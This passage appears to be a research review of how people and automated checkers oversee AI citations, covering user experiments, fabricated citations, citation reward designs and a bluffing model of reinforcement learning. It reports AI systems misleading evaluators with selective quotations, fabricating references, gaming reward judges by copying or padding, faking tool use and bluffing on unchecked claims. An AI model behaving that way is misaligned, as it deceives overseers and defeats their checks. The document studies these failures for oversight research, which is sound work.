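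Judging importance means considering the number of patients, the deaths and readmissions prevented, and the cost. Someone still has to decide how much a prevented death counts compared with a prevented readmission, and compare nurse calls with every other possible change in care. Two experts could accept all the figures and still rank the options differently.

Much also depends on who divides the claim. An assistant that splits its own sentence 3 might list the two published findings and cite both correctly, but omit the explanation that nurses could have noticed symptoms early. Every listed part would pass the check, with no sign that anything was missing. The overseer would have to think of the missing explanation or find another person or model that could.

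## Experiments on people who check AI answers with citations

A citation helps overseers only if they open the source and judge it correctly, and failures at both steps are common. People who never open the source, like the reviewers who missed fabricated references, need a reason to check it or a quicker way to do so. Others read the evidence and still accept a false claim, so they need help judging it. Getting people to open the source does not ensure that they judge it well.

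### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random ones, taken from the results for other people's questions. Both kinds appeared as small numbers that showed a web address when hovered over.

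Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their regression gives this little support. Valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.27 points less, an increase of only about 0.1 points, which could easily be chance.

The gap between valid and random citations is also suspicious, because the two looked identical until someone hovered over them, and participants did so for only 10 percent of the answers with citations. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the groups. If chance can produce a gap of that size, it could also account for much of the 0.39 points. The analysis overstates the certainty of the results because it treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten.

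Trust ratings also don't show whether people trusted the right answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without explanations and clickable sources.

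In one experiment, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, so citations can improve accuracy as well as trust. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which reviews this experiment, adds that people who verified the sources were better at telling when to rely on the model, though they still relied on it too much. People chose whether to check, so those who did may already have been more careful.

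### How often people open sources

Outside experiments, people rarely check the sources cited in AI answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examines the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1 percent of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an overview.

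The true rate of checking is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview and collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. Many searches also concern facts that aren't worth checking.

People who use research assistants have more reason to look at the sources. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. Clicking a citation in an Asta report opens a card with excerpts from the cited paper. Users looked at these excerpts more as they gained experience, but the median session with the report-writing tool lasted only eight minutes.

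Eight minutes is far too short to check every citation in a report. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that Asta's reports contain 1,500 to 4,000 words and about 75 in-text citations. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) gives a rough idea of the time each citation might take. Its participants took a median of 145 seconds to answer a question about an inconsistency in a scientific paper when researchers had picked out the relevant parts, and 169 seconds when they had to use the whole paper. At those speeds, checking 75 citations would take between three and three and a half hours, for a report that Asta writes in about two minutes. In eight minutes, a user would check about three citations.

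### Reading the evidence and still getting it wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 participants each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Half of the claims were false, and other people had written them from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. Sixteen participants saw only the claims, 16 also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and 16 saw a short explanation from ChatGPT that said whether the claim was true. ChatGPT was given the same passages and was correct on about 78 percent of the claims.

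Across all claims, accuracy was 59 percent with no help, 73 percent with the passages and 74 percent with the explanation. People took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. The results are very different when split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
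| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They scored 74 percent overall, but would have scored 78 percent by agreeing with every explanation.

The condition in the last row is the closest to a cited report, because the explanation cited passages shown on the same screen. People in this group took 2.7 minutes per claim, and most said they based their judgement on the passages. They still caught only 43 percent of ChatGPT's mistakes, which was not significantly better than the 35 percent caught with the explanation alone. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that adding passages significantly reduced over-reliance. With 16 people per group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real benefit.

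Overall accuracy can hide this problem as models improve. By these figures, explanations lead to higher overall accuracy than passages when the model is right more than about 70 percent of the time. An overseer using a model that is right 95 percent of the time would score well overall while missing most of the errors they are supposed to find.

### Models trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when training rewards a model for winning people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

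The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and the argument for it, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Correct judgements earned more money. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

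| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Predicted ratings of arguments about stories | 41% | 65% |
| Stories | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 30% | 48% |

The models barely became more accurate. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time on the programs. With the first reward, they misjudged 58.5 percent of the story answers, again worse than chance.

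The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and with selective quotations from real passages. A text search would expose an invented quotation in seconds, but someone has to read the surrounding text to catch a selective one.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training. The software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward arguments for being plausible but not for being correct. When they fixed these problems for the second reward and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

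Their critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It does not change the results from people judging the finished answers, because those evaluators had the stories. The critique also suggests that a developer would make much the same mistake by using a judge that never opens the references to reward well-referenced reports.

### Assisted oversight and simple deference

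The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues provided the most encouraging early evidence for assisted oversight. Participants used an unreliable chatbot to answer 100 multiple-choice questions in one of two tasks.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 57 to 66%, depending on the prompt | 75% |
| Questions about a story, with five minutes | 49% | 59 to 67% | 77% |

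Each result for people is an average over only four participants. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each task because that person did better alone than the model did, which would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

These results seem to show that people can get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for the exam questions. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

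A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. If people knew 43 percent of the answers and guessed among four options for the rest, they would score about 57 percent, as they did alone. Suppose they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right 57 percent of the time:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

That matches their score with the model, even though the calculation assumes that nobody caught a mistake. The calculated score may be too high, because the model probably did worse on the questions that people found hard.

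The conversations fit this explanation. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. The pattern didn't appear for the story questions, where participants could ask for a quotation and look for it in the text. So the part of the original result that holds up best comes from the task most like citation checking.

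Deference is a poor strategy for oversight because it can't catch errors in anything the overseer doesn't already know. As models learn more than their overseers, people who defer will just repeat what the model says.

Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and argument, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

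GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, people without the list were right 74 percent of the time, and people with it 73 percent. Overruling the model when it was right cancelled out any accuracy they gained by correcting its mistakes. For example, if they rejected one in ten of its right answers, they could have corrected only about a quarter of its wrong ones.

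Participants' research made them more confident in both right and wrong answers, but the increase was smaller for wrong ones, so the research did help somewhat in telling them apart. Many participants treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Checking a citation should be less vulnerable to this mistake, because someone who reads the cited page and doesn't find the claim has learned that the citation is bad. Someone who searches the web and finds nothing against a claim has learned little. The participants also had to find their own sources and decide what was true, so their results are weaker evidence about checking whether a source supports a claim.

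### Remedies for not looking

Changing how sources appear on the screen has had little effect on whether people open them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) tested five designs on 394 people, most of whom never clicked on a source. Cards that showed details of the source when someone hovered over a citation got the fewest clicks, an average of 0.32. The lack of clicks may not matter if the card contains the passage that supports the claim, but a title and a web address can't replace reading the page.

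*Seeing to Think?* (2026) tested several ways of displaying sources on 372 people who wrote essays with a chatbot's help. The chatbot showed each person about 26 citations, and the essays contained about 5.5 regardless of the display. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 58 percent of people who saw five citations per answer hovered over at least one during the session, compared with 25 percent of those who saw one. Some of this difference may come from accidental hovering, because a mouse is more likely to cross a citation number when there are five than when there is one.

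The surest way to get people to check answers is to make checking part of the task. Recchia and colleagues asked participants to research each question for 20 minutes, and Wen and colleagues paid participants for correct judgements. In both experiments, participants made the effort but still missed many errors.

### Remedies for misjudging

These experiments barely tested one obvious aid, highlighting the relevant passage. Si and colleagues highlighted keywords in their Wikipedia passages but had no comparison group without highlights. In *PRISMM-Bench*, picking out the relevant parts of a paper saved participants 24 seconds per question. The true saving may be larger, because participants always worked with whole papers last, when they had more practice.

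Arguments for both sides help people catch a model's errors but make them less accurate when the model is right. Si and colleagues showed another 16 people one explanation of why each claim was true and one of why it was false. Accuracy rose from 35 to 56 percent on claims where ChatGPT's single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87 to 73 percent where it had been right. By these figures, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40 percent of the time, although an overseer who mainly wants to catch errors might still prefer it.

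Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, in which 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Those who read the arguments scored 73 percent overall, compared with 69 percent for those who didn't and 75 percent for the model alone.

When people see the AI's answer may also matter. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did worse when an AI system gave its answer before they had tried the problem themselves. An overseer checking a citation could therefore read the source and note its findings before looking at the assistant's claim.

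AI critics could help by pointing to the sentence in a source that contradicts a claim. Recchia and colleagues' main experiment came closest to testing this. It gave people lists of suggested research questions, which covered what to look up but not what they would find. Specialists reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and thought only 39 percent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

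Debate supplies a critic for each side. Recchia and colleagues note that judges in earlier experiments did better with a debate than with a single model arguing for one answer. But the single model in those experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to it was no better than guessing. It is much harder to do better than deferring to a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did when they saw only a frontier model's answer and argument.

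## Experiments on training models to cite

Developers can also use citation checks to train an assistant, by rewarding it for citations that pass. The first systems of this kind quoted their evidence so that human raters could judge answers quickly. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web through a text-based browser and save quotations as references. They then trained a reward model on raters' preferences between pairs of answers. People preferred the best version's answers to its human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time. Nakano and colleagues warned that a more capable model could pick sources that raters find convincing over sources that represent the evidence fairly.

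*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that could not invent quotations because software forced each one to match a retrieved page word for word. Raters found 80 percent of its answers to factual questions plausible and supported, and 67 percent of its answers to questions that need a longer explanation. Its developers warned that a supported claim can still be false. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan.

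### Are fake citations reward hacking?

If raters or reward models prefer answers that look well referenced, and nobody opens the references, an invented reference gets as much reward as a real one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asks whether models fabricate citations for this reason or because they cannot recall real ones. Naboulsi preregistered the study, making the hypotheses and analysis plan public before any model answered a question.

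The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concern well-known works, a third concern obscure works cited only 2 to 49 times, and a third have no correct citation. Twelve open models answered without a search tool. They were Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B, each at four stages of training. The first stage is the base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers and next train it on preferences between answers. The last stage usually includes reinforcement learning.

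Each model answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers and 40,840 citations. A program looked up the citations in databases, but it agreed with Naboulsi's own labels on only 46 percent of a sample. A language-model judge with web search therefore re-examined every citation the program had not confirmed. A later spot check found that 8 of 20 citations the program had confirmed were fabricated, so the judge also re-examined the 6,852 confirmed citations that could change whether an answer counted as fabricated. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was, and as honest if it had no citations.

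| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% fabricated | 34.2% fabricated |
| Question plus a request for at least two citations | 0.8% fabricated | 73.7% fabricated |

These are estimates from a statistical model, but the raw percentages show the same pattern. Without the second round of judging, the rise in post-trained models is smaller, from 31.7 to 57.2 percent.

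The figures for base models are low because these models rarely cite anything, not because they are honest. Only 5 to 21 percent of their answers contained a citation, depending on the model. Naboulsi later added three more models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which cites often. Its fabrication rate rose from 48 to 72 percent when the prompt asked for citations. Across all 15 models, the rate barely changed for base models but still rose from 35 to 75 percent for post-trained models.

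Asking for citations also encourages longer answers, which have more room for mistakes. Another prompt separated the two effects by asking for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated in 45.5 percent of these answers, 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi had decided in advance to count a gap of five points or more as an effect of the request itself.

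That control rules out length, but much of the effect comes from the number of citations. If each citation had a 50% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation would contain a fake 50% of the time, and an answer with two would contain at least one fake 75% of the time. The request raised the average from 0.9 to 1.5 citations per answer. When Naboulsi held the number of citations constant across the 15 models, the difference between how post-trained and base models responded to the request shrank from an odds ratio of 6.8 to 2.3. So asking for two references when a model knows of one may be enough to produce a fake.

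### "Possibly, but not proven"

The main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise fastest for obscure works, where a model has the most to gain from inventing a reference. Fabrication on questions about obscure works rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent at the final stage, but it rose about as fast for well-known works. The first test had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, because Naboulsi tested 12 models instead of the planned 23. With 15 models, the chance was 83 percent, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

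Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret. A model that supplies references whenever asked would also fail most often on works it cannot recall. And a model that has never learned of an obscure article cannot distinguish it from a nonexistent one, regardless of what its training rewarded.

The timing of the rise also counts against the reward-hacking explanation. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base level after fine-tuning on example answers and 17 times after preference training, and they did not rise further in the last stage. Fine-tuning on examples teaches imitation, with no reward to exploit. Reward hacking can therefore directly explain only the rise during preference training, although some of the example answers may have come from models that other developers had trained with rewards.

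Naboulsi also tested whether a careless evaluator would favour the models that fabricate more. A simple scoring model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the author names looked plausible, preferred the post-trained answer in 86 percent of pairs. This fell to 52 percent among pairs with equal numbers of citations, and Naboulsi concludes that the scorer rewards quantity and not scholarly appearance. The evidence that it does not reward appearance is thin, because 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, probably with no citations in either answer, and the scorer chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48. The test also shows only what a careless evaluator could reward, and the developers' reward models may have behaved differently.

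Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results, and the study never changed a reward during training. A direct test would train two copies of a model, rewarding one for every citation and the other only for citations a checker had confirmed, and compare how often each fabricates citations.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. In a second sample of 150 citations, 78 percent of those the process labeled fabricated were fabricated, and it detected 78 percent of the fabrications. One person supplied all the human labels. The judge also changed partway through, labeling 37 percent of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and 49 percent of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations was nearly the same. Tests found no clear sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others. The models all date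 from 2024 and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the results are not direct evidence about frontier models or assistants that search.

In a side experiment, a simple classifier was applied to the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B while the model processed its own citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation from questions it had not seen, the classifier would pick out the fabricated one 89 percent of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. A developer could use such a signal to choose which citations to look up, though this does not show that the model knows which citations are fake.

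### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general explanation that needs no special reward for references. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then never score worse than an admission of ignorance, so developers who select models by these scores select models that guess. The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to announce the threshold t in advance. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

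p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points.

In the fourth prompt, Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The share of answers with any citation fell from 68 to 32 percent, which suggests that models respond even to a plain instruction of this kind. At most 32 percent of the answers could then contain a fabricated citation, compared with about 52 percent of all answers to the request for citations.

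The same reasoning shows how good a citation checker has to be before it can discourage fabrication. Suppose a citation earns one point if it passes and loses c points if the checker flags it, while leaving it out earns nothing. If the checker flags a share d of fabricated citations and a share f of good ones, the average scores are

fabricated citation: (1 − d) − d × c

good citation: (1 − f) − f × c

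Suppose a model gains one point for each citation the checker passes and loses c points for each one it flags. If the checker flags a fraction d of fabricated citations and a fraction f of good ones, then fabricated citations lose points on average and good ones gain them when c is between (1 − d)/d and (1 − f)/f. Such a penalty exists whenever d is greater than f. In the test by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from memory, flagged 47.6 percent of bad references and 5.0 percent of good ones, so any penalty between 1.1 and 19 points would work. A mediocre checker is therefore enough at the start of training, though d may fall as the model learns what the checker misses.

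### Rewards for supported claims

Research assistants retrieve real documents, so their developers have more to gain from rewarding support than existence. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open assistant with eight billion parameters and published the exact reward. Software divides a report into claims. For each claim with a citation, a language-model judge scores support (r) as 1, 0.5 or 0 and relevance (p) as 1 or 0:

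claim score = 2rp / (r + p)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that match a retrieved snippet

If r and p are both 0, the claim scores 0. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge thinks it doesn't need one and 0 if the judge thinks it does.

This formula gives credit for weak citations and padding. A half-supported claim with a relevant source gets two thirds of a point, and a report whose citations are all real but support nothing still gets 0.4. If five of ten cited claims have full support and the other five have none, the reward is 0.70, and adding ten obvious sentences that need no citation raises it to 0.85.

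Shao and colleagues describe a different exploit, in which a model copies retrieved text word for word. Copying also earned near-perfect citation scores on ALCE. Their main defence is to keep changing the criteria during training. A second language model compares several reports on the same question and writes new criteria that separate the good ones from the bad, including penalties for habits such as copying.

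The citation reward may have contributed little. In the main training run, it was active only for the first 650 steps. When Shao and colleagues split a run into branches with and without the reward, they found that the two performed comparably, and they credit the gains to the criteria about content. This is close to the experiment needed to answer Naboulsi's question, but it compared overall performance, not fabrication.

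In Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, citations play a similarly small part:

total reward = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The software first gathers documents on a topic, then writes the question and the content criteria from them, so each factual criterion has a source. A report could still score 0.8 if it stated every expected fact but cited none of them correctly.

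Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, connect citations more closely to the answer. Their agents solve puzzles with several links. An invented example would be to find the birthplace of the architect who designed the library where a certain novelist worked. A language model splits the puzzle into single statements. An agent gets credit for a statement if its final response names the people and places involved, the pages it cites support the statement, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. A wrong answer earns nothing. A right answer earns

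0.7 + 0.3 × (credited statements / most credited statements in any attempt at the same question)

The table compares three versions of their 30-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is measured on BrowseComp. The other columns cover only the questions that all three versions answered correctly, with about ten statements per question.

| Training | Accuracy | Pages cited | Statements the pages support | Supported statements connected to the answer |
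|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 18.9% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Reward for correct answers and credited statements | 24.8% | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding agents only for correct answers made their evidence worse. Zhang and colleagues found that these agents often worked from the last few links of a puzzle and never checked the rest. The citation reward reversed this, but even then only about half of the agents' statements were both supported and connected to the answer.

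The gains depended on closing loopholes. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent cannot earn credit by citing everything it finds. When they dropped the requirement that statements connect to the answer, agents learned to satisfy single statements with people or places unrelated to the answer, and a smaller model's accuracy fell from 17.5 to 15.1 percent. Giving citation credit to wrong answers as well as correct ones reduced the model's accuracy to 13.3 percent, below its level before reinforcement learning. Raising the weight on citations from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the same model's score on GAIA, a test for general assistants, from 50 to 42 percent.

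One remaining loophole is that the judge reads all the cited pages together, so an agent gets full credit even if it attaches each page to the wrong sentence. A reader who follows the citations would then look for the evidence in the wrong place.

### Rewards for using the source

A model can cite a document that fully supports a sentence without having used that document to write it. Wallat and colleagues looked for such citations in Command R+, which its developer, Cohere, trained to write answers with references. Under Cohere's instructions, the model writes the answer first without citations and then again with them. The researchers took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, usually two to four words or word fragments, and added them to other documents. When the model used the phrase again, they counted how often it cited the altered document.

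| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |
| Relevant document the model had not cited | 57% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful, but this figure comes from tests with doctored documents, not ordinary citations. Citing a relevant document after the phrase has been added to it is not obviously wrong. The 12 percent rate for random documents is clearer evidence that matching words alone can lead a model to cite a document.

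In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem they call tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns its reward by making well-formed searches and reaching the right answer, but its reasoning does not depend on what the searches return. They retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with extra tools and the usual rewards for format and correct answers. It then made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 percent to the tool that opens pages. In another test, they replaced the text returned by a search with the word "content", and DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on.

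Their remedy makes the agent declare what it uses. After each search, it has to state whether the results were helpful and list the identifiers of the documents it relies on. The citation reward for that step is +1 if three conditions hold, and −1 otherwise:

- The declaration follows the required format.
- The agent cites at least one document if it answered "yes" and none if it answered "no".
- Every identifier belongs to a document that the search returned.

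An agent could meet all three by always answering "yes" and citing the first result. A second reward therefore tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence. When the agent has answered "yes", the software replaces the cited text with unrelated text and rewards the resulting fall in the probability of "yes". A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. When the agent has answered "no", the software inserts an invented passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in that probability. A third reward comes from a judge that scores how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. A reward for correct answers gradually replaces the judge's reward.

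The new agent scored higher than DeepResearcher on all seven question sets when a language model judged the answers, for example 78.0 against 66.6 percent on 2WikiMultihopQA. When answers were scored by word overlap with the correct answer, it scored slightly lower than DeepResearcher on two of the seven. Adding a useless tool lowered the new agent's score on a set of biomedical questions by 1.7 points and DeepResearcher's by 7.1. When the search returned only the word "content", the new agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

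In these results, the trained agent answers better and chooses tools more sensibly, but Ma and colleagues do not report how often its claims depend on its sources. Their test measures only whether the "helpful" verdict changes. An agent could learn to recognise relevant documents and still write its answer from memory. The reward for accepting invented passages may also teach the agent to respond to whatever looks relevant, whether or not it is true.

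### How far each reward reaches

The table compares each reward with the levels of checking, which go from existence to support, source use and finally truth. The third column shows how a model can earn the reward and still fail at something the reward does not measure.

| What earns the reward | Level it reaches | How a model can exploit the gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many citations | None | Invent references | Fits the data, but unproven |
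| Identifiers of retrieved documents | Existence | Cite any retrieved document | Possible in principle |
| Raters' approval of quoted evidence | Support | Quote a false or one-sided source | GopherCite's slogan; selective quotation in the experiment by Wen and colleagues |
| A judge's verdict on support | Support | Copy the source, or add claims that need no citation | Developers describe copying; padding follows from the formula |
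| A "helpful" verdict that changes with the evidence | Part of source use | Recognise relevant documents, then answer from memory | Untested |
| A correct final answer | Truth of that answer | Guess, or skip the evidence | Agents cited fewer pages and supported fewer statements |

The last row shows why developers cannot reward only the highest level and expect the others to follow. A model can reach a right answer through a shortcut, and developers can reward right answers only when they already know them, which is possible for puzzles but not for most research questions.

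Combining several rewards closes some gaps, but each additional judge has errors that a model can learn. Shao and colleagues found that the versions with the highest reward in training were not always the best on outside benchmarks, and suspect that some had adapted to the training judge's preferences. To know whether citations have really improved, an overseer therefore needs a check that the developer kept out of training, preferably one carried out by a different model or a person.

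## Experiments on whether oversight carries over to claims nobody can check

An assistant trained on citation checks will also make claims that those checks don't cover, such as that an idea is new or that its own calculation ran correctly. Its reward never depended on whether these claims were true. How honest they are depends on the rule the model learned from the checked claims, and more than one rule fits the same training.

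### Rules that earn the same reward

A model could learn to say what is true or to say what the checker accepts. If the checker is right about every claim in training, both rules produce the same sentences and earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour either rule and nobody can tell from the output which one the model learned. The rules can produce different sentences when a claim is one that no checker reaches. The first rule still requires the truth, while the second either requires nothing in particular or leads the model to write whatever a checker would probably accept if it checked the claim, such as a confident sentence in the style of a good review.

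Paul Christiano and colleagues made this argument in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report on how to elicit a model's knowledge when people can't check its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the underlying problem, in which a video game agent earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right.

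Another possibility is that the model learns to cite accurately but otherwise behaves as before. Its uncheckable claims would then get neither better nor worse.

Training on checkable claims might also make a model honest about claims nobody can check, because telling the truth may be a simpler rule to learn than satisfying the checker. A model that already represents whether a sentence is true can rely on that representation to tell the truth, but to satisfy the checker it must also predict what the checker will accept. Honesty might also spread without being rewarded directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a second trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. Rewarding citations would likewise produce more admissions of gaps if well-cited answers tend to contain them,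 but it would produce bolder answers if well-cited answers tend to be bolder. A trait that never appears in the model's answers cannot spread this way.

A model might learn the second rule, predicting the checker, because checkers make mistakes. Suppose the checker rejects the truth and accepts a falsehood on 5 percent of training claims. A model that always tells the truth earns 0.95 points per claim, and one that predicts the checker perfectly earns 1. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each round of training reinforces a behaviour in proportion to how common it already is multiplied by how much more it earns than the alternatives. The 0.05-point advantage therefore has little effect while checker-following is rare, but the effect compounds over a long training run.

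### When an unchecked claim pays better

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a short Python program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a computer can confirm, or answer "correct", which no number of passed tests can prove. Answering "correct" earns a reward of b without being checked. Answering "buggy" earns r if the program fails on the given input and nothing if it doesn't. A model that bluffs by answering "correct" about a buggy program therefore always earns b.

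The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a buggy program, a bluff earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, or pr on average. If p is 0.7 and b is 1, bluffing earns more on average unless r is at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43. With r at 1.2, a group of two bluffs and six attempts has an expected average reward of 0.88. The bluffs score 0.12 above that and the attempts average 0.04 below it, so the model tends to bluff more often after the update.

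The full condition for a step to make the model more honest is

p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate of honest attempts, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. A program that the model calls "buggy" half the time gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that always gets the same verdict has a weight of zero, because its group contains no differing verdicts to compare.

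The term κ measures the effect of training on correct programs. The model is rightly rewarded for answering "correct" on these, but each update towards that answer also makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct.

κ = s × (Wₒ × c) / (Wₜ × b)

Here, s compares how far an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on buggy programs with how far an update on a buggy program shifts it. Wₒ and Wₜ are the total weights of the correct and buggy programs, and they shrink as the model's verdicts settle. c is how much more reward the model gets for the right answer than for the wrong one on a correct program. If κ is 1, which is near what Bottman and Oblomkov measured on code, r has to exceed 2/0.7, or about 2.86. Once the verdicts on the correct programs have settled, Wₒ is close to zero and the threshold for r falls back to 1.43.

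The derivation is sound for small steps, but it replaces each program's influence on every other with an average for each kind. It also gives only the direction of one step, and where a run ends depends on how p̃ and κ change along the way.

### Results on logic puzzles

Most of the experiments used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language, because a program can generate them with known answers. In each puzzle, the model gets facts and rules and has to decide whether a goal follows from them. It earns b for claiming without proof that the goal follows, and r for claiming that the goal doesn't follow and listing everything that does.

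Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven conditions, including two code models and a set of school maths problems. When they measured p before training, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in bluffing. Below 1, the outcome depended on whether the reward involved a real check. They compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery gave no extra reward for getting better. For puzzles with no derivation, the table gives the share on which the model said there was none.

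| Puzzles | pr/b at the start | Reward | Honest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs two levels deep | 0.95 | Checker | 68–85% (4 runs) |
| Proofs two levels deep | 0.95 | Lottery | 20% or less (4 runs) |
| Proofs three levels deep | 0.92 | Checker | 20–47% (3 runs) |
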